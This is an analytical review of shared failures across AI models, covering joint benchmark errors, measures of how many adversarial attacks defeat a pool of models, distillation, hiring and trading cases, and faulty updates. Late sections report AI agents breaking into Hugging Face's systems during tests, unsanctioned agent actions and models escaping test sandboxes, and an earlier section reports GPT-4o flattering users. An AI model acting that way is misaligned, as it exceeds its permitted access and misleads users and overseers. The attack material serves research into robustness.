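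The direct approach is to count and read the questions that every model missed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 that they all missed. If the models had picked among nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. Its actual share ranged from 23% to 100%. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. At least some of this agreement came from mistakes in the test.

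*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* had the same problem on a larger scale. The first version, from June 2026, reported that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted, and treated this as evidence of a blind spot shared by the whole industry. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the study's website, withdrew the result in September. Sixteen of the 17 questions had been marked against reference answers that no response could match, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", and in the other case the answer had been cut off. The corrected count is 0 of 330, which is compatible with all the models failing together on up to about 1% of such questions.

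Other results from June were also overturned. In the first version, every model missed the same 10 of 79 science questions when answering without multiple-choice options. Most of those questions made no sense without the options, and at least one model correctly answered each of 54 questions that did. On competition programming problems, the models never all failed once the marking accepted every correct output. The only remaining joint failure is on a single MMLU-Pro question out of 124, which independent raters judged ambiguous.

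Mistakes in an answer key can also raise the correlation between two models, because both lose the mark when both are right. Suppose that the key is wrong on 2% of questions and that the two models otherwise err independently. The measured correlation then depends on how good the models are:

| True error rate of each model | Measured error rate | Measured ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.4% | 0.04 |
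| 5% | 6.9% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.66 |

A few questions with faulty answer keys hardly affect the results for weak models but dominate the results for strong ones. This could partly explain why more accurate models appear to make more similar mistakes. When the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and be recorded as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues' figures could include such cases, and so could the 51 questions out of 1,000 that all nine of Kohli's models missed. Someone would have to read the questions to find out, because faulty keys and real shared blind spots produce the same correlations.

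### Which baseline to compare with

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement would be normal. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that researchers' choice of this baseline largely determines their conclusions. The criticism comes from within the field, since Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan on the original model of algorithmic monoculture in hiring.

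Their main example is question difficulty. Kim's baseline assumes that each wrong option is equally likely, and Goel's adjusts for the models' accuracy, but neither allows for some questions being harder than others. Jo and colleagues added difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that calculates the chance of a right answer from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They count any remaining correlation as excess. They applied this method to the two leaderboards, with 72 and 451 models.

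Treating all questions as equally hard gave a leftover correlation slightly higher than in the earlier studies. Letting difficulty vary removed most of it, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee identified variation in difficulty as the reason separately written programs fail together.

The adjustment also has a weakness, because it estimates a question's difficulty only from how many models miss it. When Jo and colleagues first fitted their method to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. As the researchers added other developers' models, some of which got those questions right, OpenAI's models began to look correlated. The same happened with 57 programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of them used random forests, a method that averages many decision trees,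 and these looked uncorrelated until the researchers added programs of other kinds.

Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question features makes the errors independent. A baseline that includes those features can therefore explain all of the correlation. For example, two identical deterministic copies always fail together, but their errors are formally independent if the baseline sets the chance of error to 1 on every question they miss and 0 on every other question.

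They therefore advise researchers to decide in advance which kinds of similarity count as normal, and to check whether the results hold under several reasonable baselines. They conclude that some monoculture remains on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When the method included two kinds of ability, it split the models into two clusters, which matched shared contributors and model families better than they matched skill in particular subjects. They could not decide whether HELM's models are independent apart from ability, or all so similar that the similarity cannot be detected in the data.

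Difficulty that all models share can't explain the gap between copies and different models in the experiment by Begin and colleagues, because both figures come from the same questions, although it may account for much of the 0.40 between different models. For the same reason, it can't explain the rise in correlation after preference training. The effect of a shared company or architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard also holds despite this objection, since it agrees with the clusters that Jo and colleagues found.

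The 60% agreement on HELM is much weaker evidence. The one-in-three baseline holds only if the three wrong options are equally tempting, and test writers usually include one that is more tempting. The finding that stronger models are more alike is also weakly supported. Strong models miss mainly the hardest questions and those with wrong answer keys, so their few errors would overlap even if the models had little else in common.

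The adjustment should not reassure an operator too much. If two models both give a patient the wrong dose because the question was hard, the second model has not protected the patient, even if their errors are independent after the adjustment. The unadjusted rate on realistic questions is the right figure for predicting how often a group of models will fail together. The adjusted rate helps the operator choose a remedy. If joint failures come from a shared origin, a model with a different origin should help, but if they come from difficulty, the operator needs better models or better information.

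### Predicting joint failure from ordinary answers

Since company names are little help in predicting which models will fail separately, an operator would like another way to do it. Tieman and Markou tried to use the open-ended answers they had collected. They relied on file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. Two answers that compress much better together than apart share patterns. Some of that similarity comes from using the same letters and symbols equally often, so the researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the answers and subtracted the similarity they found there. The remainder reflects how a model orders its text, and they call differences in this ordering generative-process diversity.

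They then gave the same 38 models ten unrelated tests, including science, mathematics and reasoning questions, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. Their baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers by measuring how often the other 36 models' errors coincide on each question. But it uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not fully account for how hard each question is. This matters less here than in the earlier studies, because the aim is to find which pairs fail together more than others, and all pairs answered the same questions.

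Pairs whose texts differed more in this way shared fewer errors. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (margin of error −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but the margin of error excluded zero on only four. It was strongest on the two hardest sets of expert questions, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340). The overall correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after the other factors, so the measure is a weak predictor of shared errors for any particular pair.

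Similarity in meaning, which the Artificial Hivemind study had measured, did not predict shared errors. The excess of shared errors was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. With the compression measure, it fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. This result depends on subtracting the scrambled texts; without that step, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more errors.

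Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than the baseline predicts. Tieman and Markou have not yet used their measure to choose a group of models and check whether that group makes fewer joint errors than one chosen by accuracy alone.

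## Tests of whether one attack works on a whole pool of models

Error rates on ordinary questions don't reliably predict how models will hold up against attacks, because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose two models each fail on one input in a million, and both fail on one input in a billion. Their error correlation is about 0.001, so in ordinary use they are close to independent. But an attacker who finds an input on which both fail can defeat both every time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the rate of accidental joint failure depends on the average squared difficulty over all inputs, but an attacker searches for the hardest input.

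An attacker can also repeat a success. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies to security because a system's owner doesn't know when the next new kind of attack will come. But once an attacker has found a hole, others may use it intensively until somebody fixes it. They also say the main objection to identical spares is that anyone who can defeat one system will have no trouble with a second copy.

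### Computer networks that run one operating system

Security specialists argued over the same problem two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had made computer networks fragile. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They mainly feared cascade failure, in which each infected computer attacks others. Nimda and Slammer, worms that copied themselves from machine to machine, spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Extra computers protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach them all. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

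In a 2004 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Ed Felten called the added risk of a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Popular products attract more attackers, and a worm spreads faster when most of the machines it tries to infect have the flaw it exploits.

Critics mostly accepted the danger but disputed the remedy. A month before the report came out, Crispin Cowan (2003), chief scientist at the security company Immunix, argued on a mailing list that defeating two different systems takes an attacker somewhat less than twice the effort of defeating one, because the two will share some design mistakes. Running both costs the defender somewhat more than twice as much as running one, because the two must also work together. According to Felten's account, *Monoculture Debate*, Scott Charney of Microsoft said in a 2004 debate with Geer that attackers facing two operating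 systems would learn to attack both. They might not need to attack both, since Slammer caused widespread disruption by infecting fewer than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. Felten thought that Geer was right about the danger and that Charney was right that nobody had offered a convincing remedy.

Bradner (2004) called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant", since an organisation would struggle to find more than three operating systems to choose from. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith compared a company's computers to an airline's fleet. An airline buys few types of aircraft because fewer types are cheaper to run, even though a design defect could ground them all.

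Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later moved towards the critics. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differed in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. He also thought one system set up by experts was safer than two set up by people who knew each less well, and that a network with two systems was open to attacks on either.

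Geer (2005) reported a paper that seems to contradict this last point. The paper found that adding a second platform reduces the risk from monoculture even if the second is less secure. Both can be right, because a second platform leaves some machines running after an attack but also gives the attacker another way in.

A 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, made the trade-off more precise. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University divide attacks into three kinds:

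| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how somebody set up a machine | Uniform machines, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| Technology | A flaw in the software itself | Diverse machines, because they have different flaws |
| Trust | The trust that other machines place in a compromised one | Uniform machines, because diverse ones offer more ways in |

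The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform machines, mainly because participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm this. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easy configuration mistakes were gone, so they recommended adding small automatic differences between machines, such as where each one stores a program's data in memory. An attack written for one layout will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009) defended combining uniform machines with these automatic differences in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*.

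The closest equivalent for copies of a language model is probably to give each copy a different temperature or role, which may do little against an attack that works reliably.

### Counting the attacks a pool requires

Cowan's claim that two systems take less than twice the effort to defeat was a judgement, and nobody in the debate had a way to measure it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for pools of AI models. An attack is an altered input, within set limits, and it defeats a model if the model's response falls outside what counts as safe. For a pool of M models,

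systemic adversarial robustness = (smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of the pool) / M.

A low value means that a few attacks are enough to defeat the whole pool. The two usual measures can miss this, because the attack success rate measures each model separately and the transfer rate measures how many models a single attack defeats. Suppose two pools have ten models each, and the best single attack on each pool defeats five. In one pool, a second attack defeats the other five, so it takes two attacks to defeat them all and the value is 0.2. In the other, each of the remaining five models needs its own attack, so it takes six and the value is 0.6.

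An attack that defeats one of M identical deterministic copies defeats them all. The smallest number of attacks is therefore one, whatever share of the pool the attacker wants to defeat, and the value is 1/M, the lowest possible. That is 0.1 for ten copies and 0.0001 for 10,000, however obscure the weakness is. Because this minimum depends on M, values for pools of different sizes are hard to compare directly.

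The definition assumes deterministic models, but random sampling would give copies little protection against repeated attempts. If an attack works on a copy 30% of the time, sending it once to each of 10,000 copies defeats about 3,000 of them. Sending the same attack ten times to each copy defeats about 9,700.

The measure equals 1 when every model needs its own attack, but the researchers also set it to 1 when no set of attacks reaches the chosen share. It therefore has to be read together with the success rate against single models.

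Finding the smallest set of attacks is too slow for large problems, so the researchers estimate its size step by step. They look for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat with the rest. This can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack defeats models 1 to 3 of a pool of six, another defeats models 4 to 6, and a third defeats models 2 to 5. This method starts with the third attack and then needs both of the others, although the first two would have been enough. The researchers prove that, if every step finds the best available attack, the estimate is at most 1 + ln(n) times the true number, where n is the number of models to defeat. For eight models, that is about three times. Real searches also miss attacks, so the published values are upper limits, and fewer attacks may be enough to defeat the pools.

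### Digit classifiers

The first test used pools of 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits. In the low-diversity pool, the programs had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. The medium-diversity pool also varied the training, for example by resampling and distorting the images. The high-diversity pool varied the design as well. An attack was a small change to an image's pixels, and it worked on a program if the program changed its answer.

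The high-diversity pool was much harder to defeat as a whole than the other two when the researchers allowed only the smallest changes to the inputs, and it kept its advantage when they allowed larger ones. This fits the probability models, in which repeating a training method leaves the same inputs hard, while a different method can change which inputs are hard. However, 16 of the 20 programs in the high-diversity pool were convolutional networks, a design made for images, and the other pools had none. If those networks are individually harder to attack, some of the advantage came from stronger programs rather than from differences between their weaknesses.

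The second test examined distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. The researchers trained a separate network that classified 99.5% of test images correctly and used it to label 240,000 more images. They then trained the 20 high-diversity programs further on those labels. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on single programs barely changed, so testing each program separately would not have shown that the pool had become easier to defeat.

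The shared teacher may not be the whole cause, because the programs also trained on the same 240,000 images. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed to train another pool on those images with correct labels, or with labels from a different teacher for each program, but they report no such comparison.

### Language models with a shared teacher

Distillation is common among language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, which come from two other developers. Users have also trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and published the results. An operator who picks models from different companies may therefore get several that were trained on the same model's outputs.

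Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a medium pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family and one Llama, and a large pool of eight models from five developers. They measured each pool before distillation, after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks were altered versions of 100 harmful requests, and a separate program judged whether each response was harmful. Multiplying the published values by the size of the pool gives the average number of attacks per request:

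| Pool and target | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: all six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Medium: at least three | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Large: all eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Large: at least four | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

If the models were identical copies with a shared weakness, an attacker would need only one attack in every cell. Defeating all of the original models took far more than one, but one or two attacks were usually enough to defeat half of either pool. After both rounds of distillation, about one attack was enough to defeat half of the medium pool, as it would be for identical copies.

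Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the number of attacks needed for the whole pool by about 6% in the medium pool and 25% in the large one. A second round of training, on Opus's outputs, reduced it by a further 44% and 6%, respectively. Because Opus always came second, the experiment can't separate the effect of Opus as a teacher from the effect of more training.

These results are weaker evidence than the digit experiment that models came to share weaknesses, because individual models also became easier to attack. In a third pool of ten small models, the measure for defeating 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the robustness of single models fell by 5.3%. The researchers conclude that their measure is more sensitive, but some of that sensitivity comes from how they score failed searches. If one attack defeats five of six models and nothing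 defeats the sixth, the value for the whole pool is 1. If further training makes the sixth model vulnerable to the same attack, the value falls to 1/6, although only one model has changed.

Defeating half of a pool depends less on the strongest model than defeating the whole pool does. For the half-pool target, the full course of distillation reduced the number of attacks by 17% in the medium pool and 31% in the large one, so the whole-pool scoring rule is not the only cause of the decline.

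The DeepSeek experiment in the appendix starts from six models without safety training, so it gives little information about how distillation affects models that have learned to refuse harmful requests. The appendix reports the same trend with other kinds of attack, but one of those comparisons used 25 requests for the original models and a separately chosen set of 22 for the distilled ones. The main text and appendix also differ on which version of Opus was the teacher and which set of requests the main attack used.

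Even so, the experiments are a reason for operators to ask which models' outputs a second model learned from, as well as which company sells it. Bradner objected that there were too few operating systems to choose from. There are many more language models, but if several of them learned from the same one, operators could have less real choice than the number of developers suggests.

### Attackers' effort and defenders' repairs

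The measure counts distinct attacks, not the effort needed to find them. An attack that defeats eight models may take far longer to find than one that defeats a single model, so a pool that falls to one attack may still be hard to defeat. The researchers also had the models' weights, which attackers of most commercial models lack, and they tested the models without the separate filters that many companies place around them. Schneier's point about firewalls applies here, since two copies behind different filters may not fall to the same attack.

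The tests also treat the pool as fixed, so they leave out an advantage of diversity, which is that it can give defenders time to respond. If a pool takes four attacks to defeat, the operator may notice the first and strengthen the remaining models before the attacker finds the other three. With identical copies, a single attack can succeed on every model before anyone notices.

A pool of identical models is easier to repair than a diverse one. If one attack defeats eight different models, the operator needs eight repairs, perhaps from five developers, and the pool stays partly exposed until the last one arrives. Copies of one model need only a single repair, provided it reaches them all. Geer and colleagues noted that the patch for the flaw Slammer used was already six months old when the worm struck. A company can replace the weights at once in every copy it runs itself, but not in copies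 other people have downloaded. Replacing everything at once also spreads any mistake in the repair, as happened with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

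## Failures of shared models and shared software in real use

Researchers can count how many people several deployed systems fail at once, but tracing those failures to a shared model is much harder because companies rarely disclose what is in the models they choose. In tests, researchers choose the models themselves and usually know something about how developers built them.

### Cases that every commercial product gets wrong

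*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses results that other researchers collected from commercial products each year from 2020 to 2022. Each product did one of three tasks: recognising the emotion in a photographed face, recognising a spoken command, or judging whether a text is positive or negative. For each task, the researchers tested three products, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu, on three or four standard datasets.

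On all eleven datasets, the three products failed together more often than independent products would have. Five of the datasets give an idea of the range. The last column multiplies the three products' error rates:

| Dataset and task | Best product wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB, emotion in faces | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
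| IMDB, positive or negative text | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| WAIMAI, positive or negative text | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| AMNIST, spoken commands | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

On most of the datasets, when the best product failed, both of the other two also failed about half the time. A customer using them as backups would have had a right answer available in only about half of those cases, and would still have needed a way to tell which product was right.

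These were different companies' products, so the joint failures did not come from copies of one model, unless some suppliers were secretly using the same one. Toups and colleagues could not check whether the products shared training data or components, because the companies disclose very little. They did test whether some cases were harder than others, using one of the face datasets, in which ten people had labelled each image. The more those people disagreed about an image, the more often all three products failed on it. But the products also failed together on some images that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

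Unequal difficulty could explain the whole excess of shared failures. If a quarter of the RAFDB photographs were 2.5 times as hard as average for every product, the rest were half as hard as average, and the products otherwise failed independently, all three would fail on 15.1% of the photographs, close to the observed 15.2%. Across all the datasets, this kind of statistical model fits best when 20–30% of cases are two to five times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. Even if the model is right, it does not explain why some photographs are harder. They may be blurred, or all three companies may have trained their products on similar faces.

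The joint failures also persisted as the products improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's product corrected about 300 more of the 12,000 WAIMAI cases than it newly got wrong. But among the cases that Baidu's and Google's products both missed, it corrected 78 and newly failed on another 78, so the number that all three missed did not change. Across all the improvements in the data, cases that both competitors missed made up 27% of a product's earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it corrected, probably because those cases are the hardest. Falling error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often all the systems fail on the same case.

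Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two well-known programs. Each had judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant, and biopsies had established the correct answers. The two dermatologists made the same mistakes more often than independent judges would have, and so did the two programs, but the dermatologists' errors overlapped more. Replacing a shared model with separate human judgments therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. On images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the programs failed together almost exactly as often as they would have if their errors were independent, which again suggests that hard images caused some of the overlap.

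How often the two programs failed on the same images depended on skin tone, while the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly. The programs failed together about 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicts for the darkest skin, and about 1.5 points less often for the lightest. A second program was therefore a worse safeguard for dark-skinned patients. However, the excess for the darkest skin amounts to only about 18 images, or 8.2% of a third of the dataset.

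### One supplier's tests at 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) came closer to observing the effect of a single supplier. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants, covering 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model scores the results from 0 to 1, and pymetrics does not recommend applicants who score below 0.5. The paper counts this as a rejection, because employers receiving thousands of applications are unlikely to look at those applicants again.

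For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics's database. The 555 models in the data were not all copies, but they were built by the same method, mostly from the same games.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if every position had rejected people independently at that rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that took into account each position's own rejection rate, and the actual figures were still significantly higher for every number of applications.

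The study provides little evidence about exact copies. Different companies shared 42 of the models, and a shared model gives an applicant the same score at each company that uses it, but very few applicants applied to two companies that shared a model. Most of the excess must therefore come from similarities between different models, from the information they shared, or from the applicants.

Shared information is a strong candidate explanation for these rejections. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly one afternoon carried those results into every application during that time. A different model given the same results might reject that person too. Letting applicants play again would test this explanation without changing any model.

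The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Some people may suit few of the positions they apply for, and competent employers would then reject them repeatedly even if those employers shared nothing. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the pattern expected if companies decided independently. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of screening by a single supplier.

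This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists wrote the applications to be equally attractive apart from characteristics such as the applicant's name, sex and club memberships. No invented applicant was much better or worse than the others, which removed an obvious reason for the same person to be rejected everywhere. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants across employers that screen separately.

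The researchers also ran a simulation in which pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 models, as if everyone had applied everywhere. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. If the models had all been copies of one model, anyone rejected by one would have been rejected by all. When the simulation limited people to models that had some applicants in common with the ones they had really faced, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

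The simulation shows that the models differed a great deal and that applying more widely helped, though less than it would have if the decisions had been independent. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* (elmerdata, 2026) takes the simulation to mean that people rejected everywhere "are not failing a test of quality". That doesn't follow, because an applicant whom 52 of 495 models recommend may still be badly suited to the jobs they want.

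The study also shows how an audit can miss a problem when one supplier provides many models. US regulators usually look more closely when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked positions separately, 10.6% of them failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. One audit can cover every deployment only if they all run the same model. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let an auditor pool data from several employers, which would hide such differences. According to the blog post, these audits also don't check how many employers rely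 on the same tool.

### Investment funds that hold the same shares

If investment managers rely on similar AI models, they may buy the same shares and later try to sell them at the same time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for similar portfolios in the holdings that large managers report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. They scored each pair of portfolios from 0, for no holdings in common, to 1, for identical proportions. Among managers with at least $500 million, the average score rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period from late 2016 to 2022. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

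Portfolios did become more similar, but it is hard to attribute this to AI. The "post-AI" period begins in the last quarter of 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and the researchers judge AI use by how often phrases such as "machine learning" appear in company filings. Mentions of AI and the similarity of portfolios both rose over the decade, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

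Portfolios can also become more alike without anyone trading. Suppose two funds each have half their money in the same large company and the rest in a company the other fund does not own. Their similarity is 0.50. If the shared company's stock price doubles and the other prices stay the same, the similarity rises to 0.80. A few large technology companies grew much faster than the rest of the market in these years, and more money went into funds that track an index.

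Meng and Chen tried to isolate the effect of AI by testing whether managers who seemed receptive to technology before 2016 converged more afterwards. They measured receptiveness as the share of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio invested in the 50 most widely held stocks. That share also determines how much a portfolio changes when the prices of those stocks rise. Meng and Chen controlled for exposure to the largest companies and for index funds, ran several further checks, and describe the causal evidence as only suggestive.

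Much larger figures have reached the press. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, reports that the same two researchers found portfolios grew more alike as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more. The story draws on their second paper, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026), in which similarity rises by 58% among AI users and 19% among other managers. But these portfolios are simulated, with settings meant to resemble the real filings. Their average similarity is 0.21 to 0.30, two to three times what the researchers found in the filings. The simulation can't show that real AI users converged faster, because the researchers' own model produced the difference between the two groups.

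The story also reports their estimate that a profitable trading pattern now loses half its value in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI became widespread. In the model,

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the rate at which a pattern fades without AI and δ is the extra fading that AI traders cause. With θ at 0.012 per month, the half-life without AI is 58 months. But the paper's summary of its settings takes the 18 months from recent trading strategies and works backwards to δ. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model and gives no independent support for the claim that AI shortened the half-life.

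Two experiments in the same story tested AI models more directly, though neither involved real money. Elm Partners, an investment firm, gave four popular models advance copies of newspaper front pages and asked them to bet on shares and bonds. All four took far more risk than suited the investor they were supposed to serve, so spreading the money across different models would not have helped. Researchers at the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading programs on language models and fooled all of them by altering the headlines they read, for example by swapping letters for nearly identical characters. In the worst case, tampering with news about one stock on one day cut a program's overall return by about 18 percentage points.

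Separate programs have also amplified one another's reactions in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, one fund's program began selling $4.1 billion of US share futures, and the price fell about 5% within five minutes. Many high-frequency trading firms, which run their own programs, stopped buying at the same moment, and falling prices triggered further automatic sales. Meng and Chen attribute the crash to similar algorithms, but the firms could have caused it without sharing any code, by reacting to the same falling price and to one another's withdrawal.

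### Two faulty updates

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon check a 21st value when it had been given only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows because Falcon runs deep inside the operating system. The mismatch had been in the software for months, but no earlier file had used the 21st value. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Computers running macOS and Linux were not affected.

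The CrowdStrike failure did not involve an AI model, but it resembles a shared flaw in a model's weights because a single event triggered the same hidden defect everywhere at once. It is also an exception to the usual claim that identical copies are easy to repair. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Sending the file to a small group of computers first would have revealed the problem, and CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases. Staged releases make identical machines differ for a few hours, which costs far less than running two security products.

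A model that runs on its developer's own servers is easier to repair. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The flaw reached everyone who used the updated model, and OpenAI fixed it for all of them without their having to do anything.

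OpenAI's account of the episode also shows how a single audit can fail for everyone. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway. A larger trial would not necessarily have helped, because the users in the trial liked the update.

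The public noticed the problem within days because it showed up in ordinary conversations. A flaw that appears only after a rare string of words might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI could recover quickly because it still had the earlier weights, which millions of people had already used. Keeping the last good version may protect an operator from bad updates as well as having a second developer's model ready, and the old version needs no new audit. It would not protect against a flaw that the old and new versions share.

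### AI agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. OpenAI and METR, which measures what AI models can do, published reports on the intrusion in August. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. If all 1,200 ran on the same weights, the 500 or so that didn't join show that copies can share a tendency without all acting on it.

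We can't calculate an error correlation from the count of 700. The agents exchanged messages, so those that joined may have persuaded or helped others. If each agent had decided alone with a 58% chance of joining, about 700 would have joined. But the same number could have joined if a handful started the attack and others followed, or if some agents had tasks that made joining more attractive. One event can't distinguish these explanations, but running the same test many times, with and without messages, could. If participation fell sharply when the agents could not communicate, separating them would be a better remedy than giving them different weights, although different models might also persuade one another less easily.

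The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%) in July 2026. For deciding whether to diversify, the breakdown by model matters more than this total, which does not show whether one model was responsible. Suppose six models had about 20 runs each. If all ten cases came from one model, it misbehaved in about half its runs, and replacing it would have solved the problem. If each model accounted for one or two, switching models would have made almost no difference.

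Using different developers' models did not prevent another series of incidents. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion article by the chief technology officer of the IT company Advania UK, counts four leading models that escaped from isolated test environments in the summer of 2026. He traces three of the escapes to one outside evaluator, Irregular, which he says made the same kind of mistake in setting up the environments. Because the mistake was in the environments, models with different weights were exposed to it. Each model still had to use the opening that the mistake created, so the tests also exposed a tendency that different developers' models had in common.

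The incidents may also have been less simultaneous than they look. According to the article, other companies hurried to disclose their escapes once one became public, rather than be caught hiding them. The article concludes that businesses should avoid depending on any single AI supplier. That advice is convenient for a company that sells IT services, and it does not follow from the article's example. The three models shared an evaluator, so a customer who bought from several developers would still have depended on that evaluator's work. A second evaluator checking the test environment would have addressed the mistake more directly.

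### Warnings from supervisors and insurers

Financial supervisors worry about concentration for much the same reason as the researchers who studied fund holdings. In April 2025, according to passages quoted by elmerdata, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based traders could "take increasingly correlated positions". The possible causes it gave were widespread use of a few suppliers' models or datasets and a general convergence on similar designs. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, called for supervisors to get a better view of these positions. Evidence from real fund holdings so far supports these warnings only weakly.

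Meng and Chen cite a caution from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that overly detailed diversity rules could make firms' algorithms more alike by limiting which ones they may use. Similarly, firms that must all pass the same risk tests may build similar models to pass them.

Insurers have a more immediate reason to care, because they depend on customers not all having losses at once. A shared flaw leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the worst-case loss far larger, as it does for a fleet of copies. The premium that covers the average loss stays the same, but the insurer needs much larger reserves for a bad year. Insuring companies in different industries and countries, the usual way to spread risk, doesn't help if they all use the same model.

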